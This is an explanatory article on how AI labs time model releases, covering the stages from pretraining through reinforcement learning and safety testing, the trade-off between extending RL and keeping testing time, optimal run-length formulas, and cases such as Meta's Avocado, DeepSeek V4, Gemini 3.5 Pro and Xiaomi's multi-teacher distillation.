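# How AI labs time model releases: dividing reinforcement-learning runs, extending them and deciding when to ship

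## From pretraining to release: the stages and what a deadline fixes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and each model goes through several stages of training and a period of testing before customers can use it. The release date depends on competing demands for time. More training would often still improve the model, but the safety tests need a finished version, and rivals, customers or investors may have made a particular date hard to postpone.

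Very few labs have published a schedule showing how they divided those weeks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may reflect the new indicators and new companies in the 2025 edition. But OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

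The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and training logs along with its models, has provided one of the few detailed timelines. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do the training). Frontier models are much larger and their builders have far more chips, so the day count doesn't apply to them, and the order of the work is more informative.

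### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that this stage can run for months on tens of thousands of chips (The Decoder, *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 of the 56 days, including a day and a half of extra training on selected material such as mathematics and code, and about a day to extend the length of text the model can handle.

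Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples, where the model learns to follow instructions by imitating written demonstrations of good answers. The Olmo team ran four versions of this step in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes), and spent about 12 more hours evaluating and merging the results.

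In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Most of the recent gains in mathematics, coding and long reasoning come from this stage.

Preference and safety training teaches the model which of two adequate answers people would rather have and which requests it should refuse. In an early version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), human trainers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, and the second model's scores served as the reward in a round of RL. Labs do this work at different stages. The Olmo team did its preference training before its RL run. OpenAI's safety work on Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, ranged from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during RL, according to the company's *Path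 to Astra* (2026).

The lab then tests a release candidate, the saved version of the model that it intends to ship unless the tests rule it out. Staff and outside groups measure what the model can do and look for ways to make it misbehave, and the lab reports the results in a document called a system card. By this time, the lab's employees may already be using the model for real work, which is called internal deployment.

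Labs often release a model in steps. General release is when ordinary customers get it. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then widen access. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported that OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 but held back the API, which developers use to build software on it, for more safety work.

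Much of this work can overlap. Staff can write safety tests while the model is still training and try them on earlier versions. OpenAI, for example, built its automated safety tests for GPT-4 partly to compare versions during training. But the last round of safety training has to come after the RL it is meant to correct, and the last tests have to come after the last change to the model.

The 56 days also exclude the time the Olmo team had already spent working out the recipe on smaller models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that preference training for the whole Olmo 3 family used 67,269 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The final runs used only 1,947 of these, and the rest went on experiments with data and settings. Development took more than 91 per cent of the GPU-hours in each post-training stage. A lab that has not settled its recipe when the base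 model arrives therefore has to allow time for those experiments too.

### How reinforcement learning works, and why its end is a choice

Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 researchers, summarizes the method in three steps in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model produces several answers to each of many questions. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely. Then the process repeats with the same questions.

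Each attempt is called a rollout. For many tasks, a short program can grade the answer. For example, when asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. The program extracts that answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Fine-tuning on examples typically uses each example once or twice, whereas this kind of RL can reuse the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. What the model learns carries over to questions it has never seen, and to some new subjects.

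Producing the rollouts can take most of the computing. In the final RL run of one of the smaller Olmo 3 models, the chips that wrote the answers used 3,305 GPU-hours and the chips that updated the weights used 472, by the figures in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. (For a larger sibling the two were equal.)

The lab periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from the middle of an RL run is a complete, working model, because the model could already answer questions before the run and each update changes it only slightly. Staff can load and test a checkpoint the same day it is saved. If the run is stable, the lab can therefore stop at many different points and have a usable model. Some checkpoints are bad because RL runs can become unstable; the Olmo team lost at least one day out of about five to instability.

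Pretraining is less flexible. Its length is usually planned in advance, because the learning rate is scheduled to fall until a chosen point. Labs can stop slightly early. Ettinger and colleagues planned their schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, when the learning rate had nearly reached its target. Even then, no one knows how good the product will be until the base model has gone through all of post-training.

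An RL run has no comparable end point. The lab stops it because scores have levelled off, another project needs the chips, or the deadline has arrived. For example, the Olmo team's RL runs for the first release of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lasted about five days. After that release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

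### Shipping from a run that continues

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert described how a lab could release several models from one long RL run. The lab would take an intermediate checkpoint, give the copy its preference and safety training, and ship it, while the original run continued and supplied the next version. He expected pretraining runs to become rarer, RL runs to become longer and releases to become more frequent.

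He contrasted this with the older pattern, in which a lab had to finish pretraining before it could apply post-training and see what the model could do. With GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, he wrote, turning a new base model into a product took so much post-training that the quality and finishing time were hard to predict. A lab that ships from a continuing run has already tested an earlier model from the same line, and is mainly unsure how much better the next checkpoint will be.

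Lambert was making a forecast, and he does not work at a frontier lab. The labs' later disclosures are consistent with his forecast but do not confirm it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted a large RL run four days earlier, after a safety pause. It said the larger runs it had held back were for "future versions of Astra", while the current version was days from release. OpenAI was therefore preparing one version for customers while training others, but it did not disclose whether they shared a run. Reporting on GPT-5.5 also fits his forecast. If it was the first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, as The Next Web reported, then the versions between them, up to GPT-5.4, came mostly from further work on base models OpenAI already had.

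### The GPT-4 interval, and what has changed

GPT-4 is the best-documented older case. OpenAI wrote that the model "finished training" in August 2022, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. By "training" it presumably meant pretraining, since it kept fine-tuning the model afterwards. It began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August, used their findings to retrain it, and was still testing the launch version on 10 March. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch, and cited concern about an industry race as one reason for taking that long.

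Those months made the model's behaviour safer but barely improved its measured ability. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and school exams, the GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7 per cent, and the version after preference training averaged 74.0 per cent. Cutting post-training short in 2022 would have lowered its exam scores very little.

That is no longer true. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake; Lambert now calls it an essential part of frontier training. An extra month after pretraining can make the model noticeably more capable, so the research team now has its own reason to want time that might once have gone almost entirely to safety work.

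The gap may also have shortened, though the evidence is poor. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report by The Information about a memo to OpenAI's staff. A model codenamed Spud had reportedly finished pretraining, and Altman, the company's chief executive, expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The release came about a month after the memo, but the report established only that pretraining was over by the time of the memo, not when it had ended. The gap was therefore at least about a month and may have been several times longer.

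### What a fixed date does

A lab need not fix a release date. In that 2024 interview, Amodei said only that Claude Opus 3.5, which had been due that year, would arrive "at some point". But once a lab commits to a date and its chip supply is also settled, it has a fixed number of weeks after pretraining. Each week added to training must then be taken from safety training, testing or launch preparation, except where the work can overlap.

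The calendar below is invented and not based on any particular lab. Real stages may be much longer or shorter. The calendar runs for 16 weeks, from the day the base model is ready to general release.

| Weeks | Main work | Alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Fine-tuning on examples | Staff write the safety tests |
| 3–10 | RL run, with a checkpoint every week | Early safety tests on the checkpoints from weeks 6 and 8 |
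| 11–12 | Preference and safety training on the week-10 checkpoint, which produces the release candidate | The RL run may continue, for the next version |
| 13–14 | Staff and outside groups test the release candidate | Staff draft the system card |
| 15 | Staged access for selected customers | Engineers fix the software around the model |
| 16 | Preparation for launch, with general release on the last day | |

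Suppose the scores are still climbing in week 10, and the research team asks for two more weeks of RL. The extension would use two of the six weeks between the planned end of the run and the release. If safety training keeps its two weeks and launch preparation its one, testing and staged access together shrink from three weeks to one. The lab could preserve testing time by starting the tests on the week-10 checkpoint, but then some of its test results would come from a model it doesn't ship. It could also postpone the release by two weeks, or do what Lambert described and ship the week-10 checkpoint on time, let the run continue, and include the later gains in the next version.

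Problems found late in the schedule disrupt it more. If testers find a serious fault at the end of week 14, and fixing it means repeating both the safety training and the tests, those four weeks push general release to week 20. A lab that insists on week 16 has two weeks to repair the model, check the repair, run staged access and prepare the launch.

Extra chips would recover only some of this time. A lab can generate many rollouts at once, but it has to make updates one after another, and each round of rollouts should come from a fairly recent version of the model. Tasks that take hours to attempt and grade will slow every round, whatever the size of the cluster. People also need time to read test results and decide how to respond.

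If pretraining overruns by two weeks and the release date stays fixed, the lab can shorten the RL run from eight weeks to six and still have a working checkpoint for safety training and a full set of tests. The model will be less capable than it would have been after the full run, though outsiders can't tell by how much. The RL run is the easiest stage to shorten by two weeks, so a planner with an immovable date has good reason to use it to absorb delays.

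## Choosing a release date and planning back from it

The 16-week calendar starts from a fixed release date. Someone at the lab has to pick that date, often while the model is still in training and nobody knows how good it will be. The team then counts back from it, which in that calendar puts the end of the RL run six weeks before release. How firmly the lab holds to this plan depends on what it would lose by missing the date.

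### Where the dates come from

Chip deliveries come closest to a hard limit, because a lab can't train on chips that haven't arrived. But late chips limit how much training fits before the release date more than they limit the date itself. The lab can start with the chips it has, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and computing, thinks developers can add new chips mid-run with enough engineering work. Documented examples are scarce. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post, reports a second-hand claim from people in the online community of EleutherAI, an open research group, that OpenAI changed the hardware partway through training GPT-4 and that this made the training longer.

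Company events also have fixed dates, but a company can show a preview at the event or promise a model for later. At Google's I/O developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it did not.

A rival's launch is a softer constraint, since a lab usually doesn't know when it will come. *The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026) lists the releases of the first three weeks of February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a major model on 5 February, the Chinese company Zhipu released a model on 11 February, and Anthropic released another on 17 February. The dates alone can't show whether any lab timed its release in response to another's.

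A customer's contract can impose a deadline by naming a delivery date. Labs rarely publish such contracts, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. A lab that needs a working product by a certain date may also be able to use another company's model. In March 2026, when Meta's new model was behind schedule, the company's AI leaders discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini for Meta's products, according to unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times.

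Executives make promises to investors, though investors don't set release dates. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that its new models would "push the frontier in the next year or so". In January 2026, when Meta projected that it would spend as much as $135 billion that year, nearly twice its 2025 total, he made a more modest promise that was easier to keep. He told investors to expect good first models that would show how fast the company was improving. Share prices give executives some reason to care about timing. Meta's shares rose 6 per cent when it released the first model in April, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell about 4 per cent on 16 July as reports of the Gemini delay spread. But one-day moves can have several causes, and neither company shipped on its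 original date.

### What a few weeks of waiting can cost

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of the 17, at 98 days.

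Suppose a lab has a model that would lead for seven weeks if released today. If the lab waits three weeks and the next competitor's release date doesn't change, the model leads for four weeks. But the extra three weeks may improve the model enough for it to stay ahead after the competitor's launch, in which case waiting lengthens the lead. The lab can use the seven-week figure to estimate how much of the lead it loses by waiting, but not whether the model will improve that much.

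The seven-week median also overstates how quickly rivals catch up. According to the dates in Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI ended three of the five longest leads since GPT-4 when o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. Since no competitor took the lead in those cases, the median time before a different lab did must have been longer than seven weeks.

Some of the changes were tiny, since any increase in the score counts as a new leader. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds tests and recalculates. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. A later version of the table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Customers would be unlikely to notice a difference that small, although a company could still advertise first place.

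The count appeared in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in early July 2026, so it leaves out later models such as Astra. For a lab that isn't in the lead, the score its next model will have to match rises about every seven weeks, on average.

### When to start if the end is fixed

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out how long a run should last if it has to finish by a fixed date. A lab that starts later has fewer months to train, but it can use better chips and methods, so each month achieves more.

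Let T be the deadline and S the day the run starts. Suppose that the amount of useful training a fixed budget buys per month grows as e^(gS), where g is the yearly rate of progress, and that the lab keeps the chips and methods it had on day S. The total is then:

**Total training = (T − S) × e^(gS)**

The best start is where the derivative of the total with respect to S is zero. That derivative is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g. Waiting longer raises the total before that point and lowers it afterwards, so the best run length is 1/g for any deadline at least that far away. A short delay makes the remaining run more efficient at a rate of g per year, but shortens it at a proportional rate of 1/(T − S) per year, and these rates are equal at the best length.

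If efficiency grows fourfold each year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, and the best length is 1/g, or about 0.72 years (8.7 months). If efficiency grows tenfold each year, g is about 2.30 and the best length falls to about 5.2 months.

The table shows what a lab would get with fourfold progress and a deadline 12 months away. One unit is a month of training at today's efficiency.

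| Start of the run | Months of training | Efficiency at the start | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| In 3 months | 9 | 1.41 | 12.7 |
| In 6 months | 6 | 2.00 | 12.0 |
| In 9 months | 3 | 2.83 | 8.5 |

Starting today and starting in six months give the same total, and the best start time gives only about 6 per cent more. A lab can miss the ideal length by some months and lose very little, so even a planner who believed the formula could choose the date for other reasons.

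The answer depends heavily on which kinds of progress are counted. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when only chips improved, 1.2 years when algorithms improved too, and 6.5 months when budgets also grew. In May 2026 they added a case where the lab can buy more chips during the run but can't change its methods, and got 10.2 months. Epoch AI later updated the version with chips and algorithms. It put algorithmic progress at 3x a year and chip progress at 1.35x, or about 4x combined, and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

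Sevilla and colleagues argue that even if a lab has no fixed deadline and can wait for a better result, competition has much the same effect as a deadline. With many labs starting runs at different times, the lab that releases the largest model in any quarter will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not it planned that. This argument assumes that the lab using the most compute wins. It also implies that competitive runs last no longer than 1/g, a limit labs could stay under without ever calculating it.

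### How labs seem to choose in practice

Students whom Epoch AI researchers mentored in 2023 checked the formula against past training runs. They began with 746 runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 were usable. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit, by then 5.4 months, but none of the other versions.

The evidence gave less support to the reasoning behind the formula. If labs delayed their runs to get better chips, they should have been using new ones. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* reports that the average run used a type of GPU released about two and a half years earlier, which gave roughly half the computing power per dollar of the best chips available. The largest runs used slightly older chips than that. There was also no sign that shorter runs used better hardware, except in 2016, for which there were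 four data points.

Longer runs got more computing per dollar, which suggests that many teams could have saved money by training for longer on the same chips. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because run lengths varied so much that some such pattern was almost inevitable. The students also wrote to researchers. Many didn't answer or said they couldn't discuss it, and those at EleutherAI said new chips and methods were too hard to predict to plan around. According to the post, the chance that the formula misdescribes past decisions is above 95 per cent.

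That confidence seems reasonable for the runs in the data, but those runs are old and the most secretive labs are least likely to have reported a length. A comment from Epoch AI that accompanies *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* nevertheless gives a similar view of current practice. Its author understands that developers mostly weigh the improvement they can see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying, but still expects a ceiling of about a year to hold. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

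The formula fits RL poorly because it assumes the lab fixes its methods at the start. A team can interrupt an RL run, change the tasks or the grading program, and resume from the last checkpoint. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* pointed out that teams can resume from checkpoints even after the learning method improves. If every improvement could be added to a run already under way, the total would be the sum of each month's efficiency from S to T, and the lab would do best to start immediately. Real RL runs fall between these two cases, because a team can add a better grading program to the current run but has to start again to use a better base model.

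The timescales are also very different. The Olmo team's extended RL run lasted under a month, and even tenfold yearly progress would put the limit on run length at about five months. A lab deciding whether to add two weeks of RL needs to know how much those weeks will improve the model, but the formula measures only the amount of training. The formula is still a reason to ask whether a later run on a better base model would use the same chips more effectively.

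### Meta's Avocado

The fullest public account of a lab setting a release date and missing it is about the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times for a March 2026 report, which The Indian Express republished.

Meta had rebuilt its AI research after its previous model, Llama 4, disappointed in 2025. It invested $14.3 billion in the start-up Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang helped assemble a group of about 100 people, which finished pretraining a model codenamed Avocado at the end of 2025. A leaked memo, which The Information obtained and The Decoder summarized, described Avocado as Meta's most capable base model so far. According to the memo, even before post-training it could compete with leading finished models in knowledge, visual perception and work in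 several languages.

Post-training began in January 2026, and at that point the team set a target of mid-March. Depending on when in January it started, this left between six and ten weeks for fine-tuning, RL, safety training, testing and launch preparation. (A less reliable account, AI Productivity's *Meta Delays 'Avocado' AI Model Again, Now Targeting May at the Earliest* (2026), has Meta first expecting the model before the end of 2025.)

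The people who spoke to the Times said that by March, Avocado had fallen short on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. It outperformed Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5, released a year earlier, but not Gemini 3, released in November. They said Meta had put off the release until at least May. A company spokesperson didn't confirm this, and repeated that the next model would be good and would show the speed of Meta's progress. If both leaks are accurate, the base model's strong results in December were a poor guide to whether the finished model could compete in March.

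On 2 April The Next Web (2026) reported, citing a Reuters source, that the release was expected in May or June. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, about three and a half weeks after the original target and three weeks before the earliest date in the leaks. Meta may have changed its plan again, or the sources may have known only part of the plan.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), a story for which Meta spoke to the outlet, identified Muse Spark as Avocado. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) gives the same sequence of events. Meta doesn't use the codename in its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), but says its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier Meta model, with less than a tenth of the compute. The leaked memo had claimed a tenfold gain over Maverick for Avocado. Muse Spark and Avocado are very probably the same project,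 but they may not be exactly the same model, because TestingCatalog (2026), which looks for unreleased features in AI products, reported in late March that Meta was testing several versions of Avocado, including a small one with 9 billion parameters.

It isn't clear how much the extra weeks helped. A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was competitive on some tasks but did not set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged that it still trailed in coding, one of the weaknesses reported in March. Epoch AI scores it at 154.6, against 153.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model that Avocado reportedly trailed. That gap is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's newest model at the time, came out in early March and scores 157.9.

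Meta seems to have accepted a model that met the standard Zuckerberg set in January but fell short of the one he set the previous July. If Meta had waited until May, its model would also have been compared with a stronger one. On launch day, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing the model that became GPT-5.5. OpenAI released it two weeks later, and the Pro version scored 161.3 on the index. Meta has not said whether OpenAI's upcoming release affected its timing.

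### DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Pro

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, never announced a date for its V4 model. In January 2026 Reuters, citing people who had spoken to The Information, reported that the lab was aiming for mid-February, around the Lunar New Year holiday on the 17th. The holiday passed without a release, and Epoch AI dates V4 Pro to 24 April, just over nine weeks later.

The cause of the delay is unknown. On 23 February, Jordamøn guessed that the work might have taken longer than planned, or that DeepSeek had looked at the month's other launches and decided its model needed to be better. The index gives some idea of how the delay affected V4's position against a competitor. V4 Pro scores 149.7, which in mid-February would have put it slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, then the latest model from Moonshot, another Chinese lab, at 148.4. By the time V4 arrived in April, Moonshot had released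 K2.6, which scores 151.4. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and a February version of V4 would probably have scored lower than the one DeepSeek shipped.

Pichai had publicly announced the original date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but the explanation for missing it comes from a leak. On 16 July, Southern's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (2026) relayed that coding was part of the problem. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) gave more of Bloomberg's account. In late June, Google had reportedly updated the training data with more programming examples, found that the model improved less than it had hoped, and restarted training. The account doesn't make clear which stage Google restarted. Repeating some fine-tuning might take days, while a new pretraining run could take months.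 Google said only that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and shipping a wide range of other models quickly.

In August, *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. On 30 September, Google announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, and a spokesperson confirmed that 3.5 Pro would not come out, according to The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).

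The weak coding results may not fully explain the delay, because Google also reorganized its AI lab during those months and several leaders of its Gemini work left. The long delay also created a new problem. By late September Google had a larger model, Argon, to show, and a repaired 3.5 Pro would have had to compete with it for customers' attention and probably for chips. Google gave Argon to selected cybersecurity partners and set no date for its public release.

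## Dividing post-training compute between stages, specialists and successors

Long before a model is ready, a lab has to divide its chips between pretraining and RL, decide whether to train one model on every kind of task or several specialist models, and reserve some chips for the next version. These decisions affect how much of the schedule the lab can still change as the release date approaches.

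### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

RL teaches a model little if the model almost never succeeds. Suppose a model earns a reward only if it gets all six steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it will succeed in about 5 per cent of its attempts (0.6 to the sixth power). At 90 per cent per step, it will succeed in 53 per cent. More pretraining raises the success rate at the start of RL, so a lab that stops pretraining too early wastes much of the RL that follows. But the gains from pretraining shrink as it goes on, and at some point using the same chips for RL would improve the model more.

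Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for that point using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models on moves from human games on the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on worked examples that list possible continuations before the chosen move. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to repeat the whole process many times, which nobody can do with a frontier model.

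To find the best split between pretraining and RL, the researchers used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining for each size. They gave each version the same fine-tuning, then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. For any total compute budget, a version with less pretraining had more compute left for RL. The researchers compared the versions' scores when each had used up the budget, and chose the split with the highest score.

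With small budgets, using nearly all the compute for pretraining worked best. For the 20-million-parameter model, the optimal share of total compute for RL grew from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as the budget increased.

Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to their results:

**Score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + B × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ a reference amount)**

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the moves in human games, and f converts it into an expected puzzle score. B is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. B was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data, so these models both scored higher at a given amount of RL and improved faster with more of it. The researchers used the formula to predict scores for 13 model sizes, trying 400 splits between pretraining and RL at each of 260 budgets. The best share for RL was about 20 per cent at the budget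 where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28 per cent at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did.

A simpler model shows what makes the share change. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute also adds a fixed amount, A, to the score. If the total budget is C and RL gets r of it, the score depends on A × log(C − r) + B × log(r). This is highest when B/r = A/(C − r), which makes RL's share B/(A + B), whatever the budget. The best share therefore rises only if pretraining becomes less rewarding or RL becomes more so. Both happened in the chess models. (The simple version leaves out the effect of pretraining on B, which is a reason to pretrain somewhat longer.)

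These shares apply to solving a puzzle at the first attempt. When the researchers gave the models 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of the compute.

The chess models are also extremely small. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2-Flash on about 26 trillion tokens, and that the model uses 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining used about 36,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run in the chess comparison, though it is not among the largest models. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems. Versions with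 more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster, but the researchers did not look for the best split in that experiment.

There is also a theoretical reason not to extend the trend too far. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) derived the best split for a much simpler learning system that can be analysed mathematically. In their model, RL's best share can rise with the budget over one range and fall over another. RL also becomes a better use of compute when the fine-tuning examples contain more errors.

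Most of the figures labs have disclosed are lower than the chess figures. The chess figures are shares of the total budget, while the labs' figures below are percentages of pretraining; 28 per cent of the total equals 39 per cent of pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from January 2025, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on H800 chips, or 3.75 per cent of the GPU-hours used to pretrain its base model. DeepSeek put the post-training budget of V3.2, released in December 2025, at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. The Olmo team's 21-day extension of its RL run comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 per cent of pretraining, if all the chips were busy throughout.

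Only outside estimates are available for other companies. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put post-training at around 5 per cent of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They think Google's share grew for Gemini 3 but was still small compared with other labs'. These estimates date from January 2026 and may already be too low.

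Giving RL a low share of compute isn't necessarily a mistake. A lab may run out of good tasks before it runs out of chips, and then moving compute from pretraining to RL would gain little. The chess researchers had a large supply of puzzles with known answers, but labs have to build or buy many of their RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that a replica of one website for training models to use a browser often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

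A single percentage also leaves out how the lab used its RL compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, separates the compute used to generate attempts, grade them and update the model, and recommends that researchers report all three along with the model's size. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts or updates because each token takes more compute to process.

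The split also affects the schedule, but not in direct proportion. Shen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and they note that the same number of operations can take different amounts of time in pretraining and in RL. Chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when a model is writing its attempts token by token, so RL that uses a quarter of the compute may take more than a quarter of the time. But moving compute from pretraining to RL also puts more of the schedule in a stage that the lab can cut short.

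### One mixed run or several specialists

Labs use RL to improve a model at many skills, including mathematics, coding and web search. The simplest plan is to mix all these tasks in one run, but progress in one skill can then weaken another. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports a related problem with one of its models. Each added kind of task left fewer examples of every other kind in each update, and the mixture became harder to balance.

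In January 2026 Xiaomi introduced a different method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the steps:

1. The lab fine-tunes the base model on examples from every domain and saves a checkpoint.
2. Teams copy that checkpoint and run RL on the copies separately, one domain each. This produces a coding specialist, a mathematics specialist and so on.
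3. Another copy of the checkpoint becomes the student. It receives tasks from all the domains and makes its own attempt at each.
4. The specialist for that domain processes the student's attempt and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write the same token at that point.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, and the process repeats with new tasks.

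The signal for each token in the student's attempt is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the specialist gives it 0.9, the signal is ln(0.9/0.6), or about +0.41, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.3 and the specialist gives it 0.03, the signal is about −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero.

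Ordinary RL often gives one score for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. This method scores every token, so the student needs far fewer attempts. Ma and colleagues tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. The student nearly matched its specialists after about 25,000 attempts at instruction-following tasks and 30,000 at software tasks. A mixed RL run needed 150,000 to 180,000 attempts in each domain to reach a similar level.

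But training each specialist had already taken about 150,000 to 175,000 attempts, so the whole process used more training than the mixed run. It can still take less time, because the specialists train simultaneously and the last stage is short.

Ma and colleagues also compared how much of the specialists' improvement each method passed on to a single model, averaged over the three domains:

| How the skills come together | Share of the specialists' gains |
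|---|---|
| Distillation from several specialists | 94% |
| One mixed RL run | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

The method's lead over a mixed run is modest, and the comparison was done by the group that developed the method. The mixed run scored slightly higher on one of the two mathematics tests. With a difference this small, a lab might well choose between the two methods based on how they affect the schedule.

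Results for the full-sized MiMo-V2-Flash were good but uneven, so Xiaomi's claim that the method keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is too strong. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1 per cent, slightly above its specialist. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the specialist's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it reached 45.4 against the specialist's 51.7, and its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

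### DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's versions

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialists, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and then put that model through a mixed RL run, according to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. For V4, it replaced the mixed run with distillation from more than ten teachers. The teachers had gone through RL, but the final model had no RL stage of its own.

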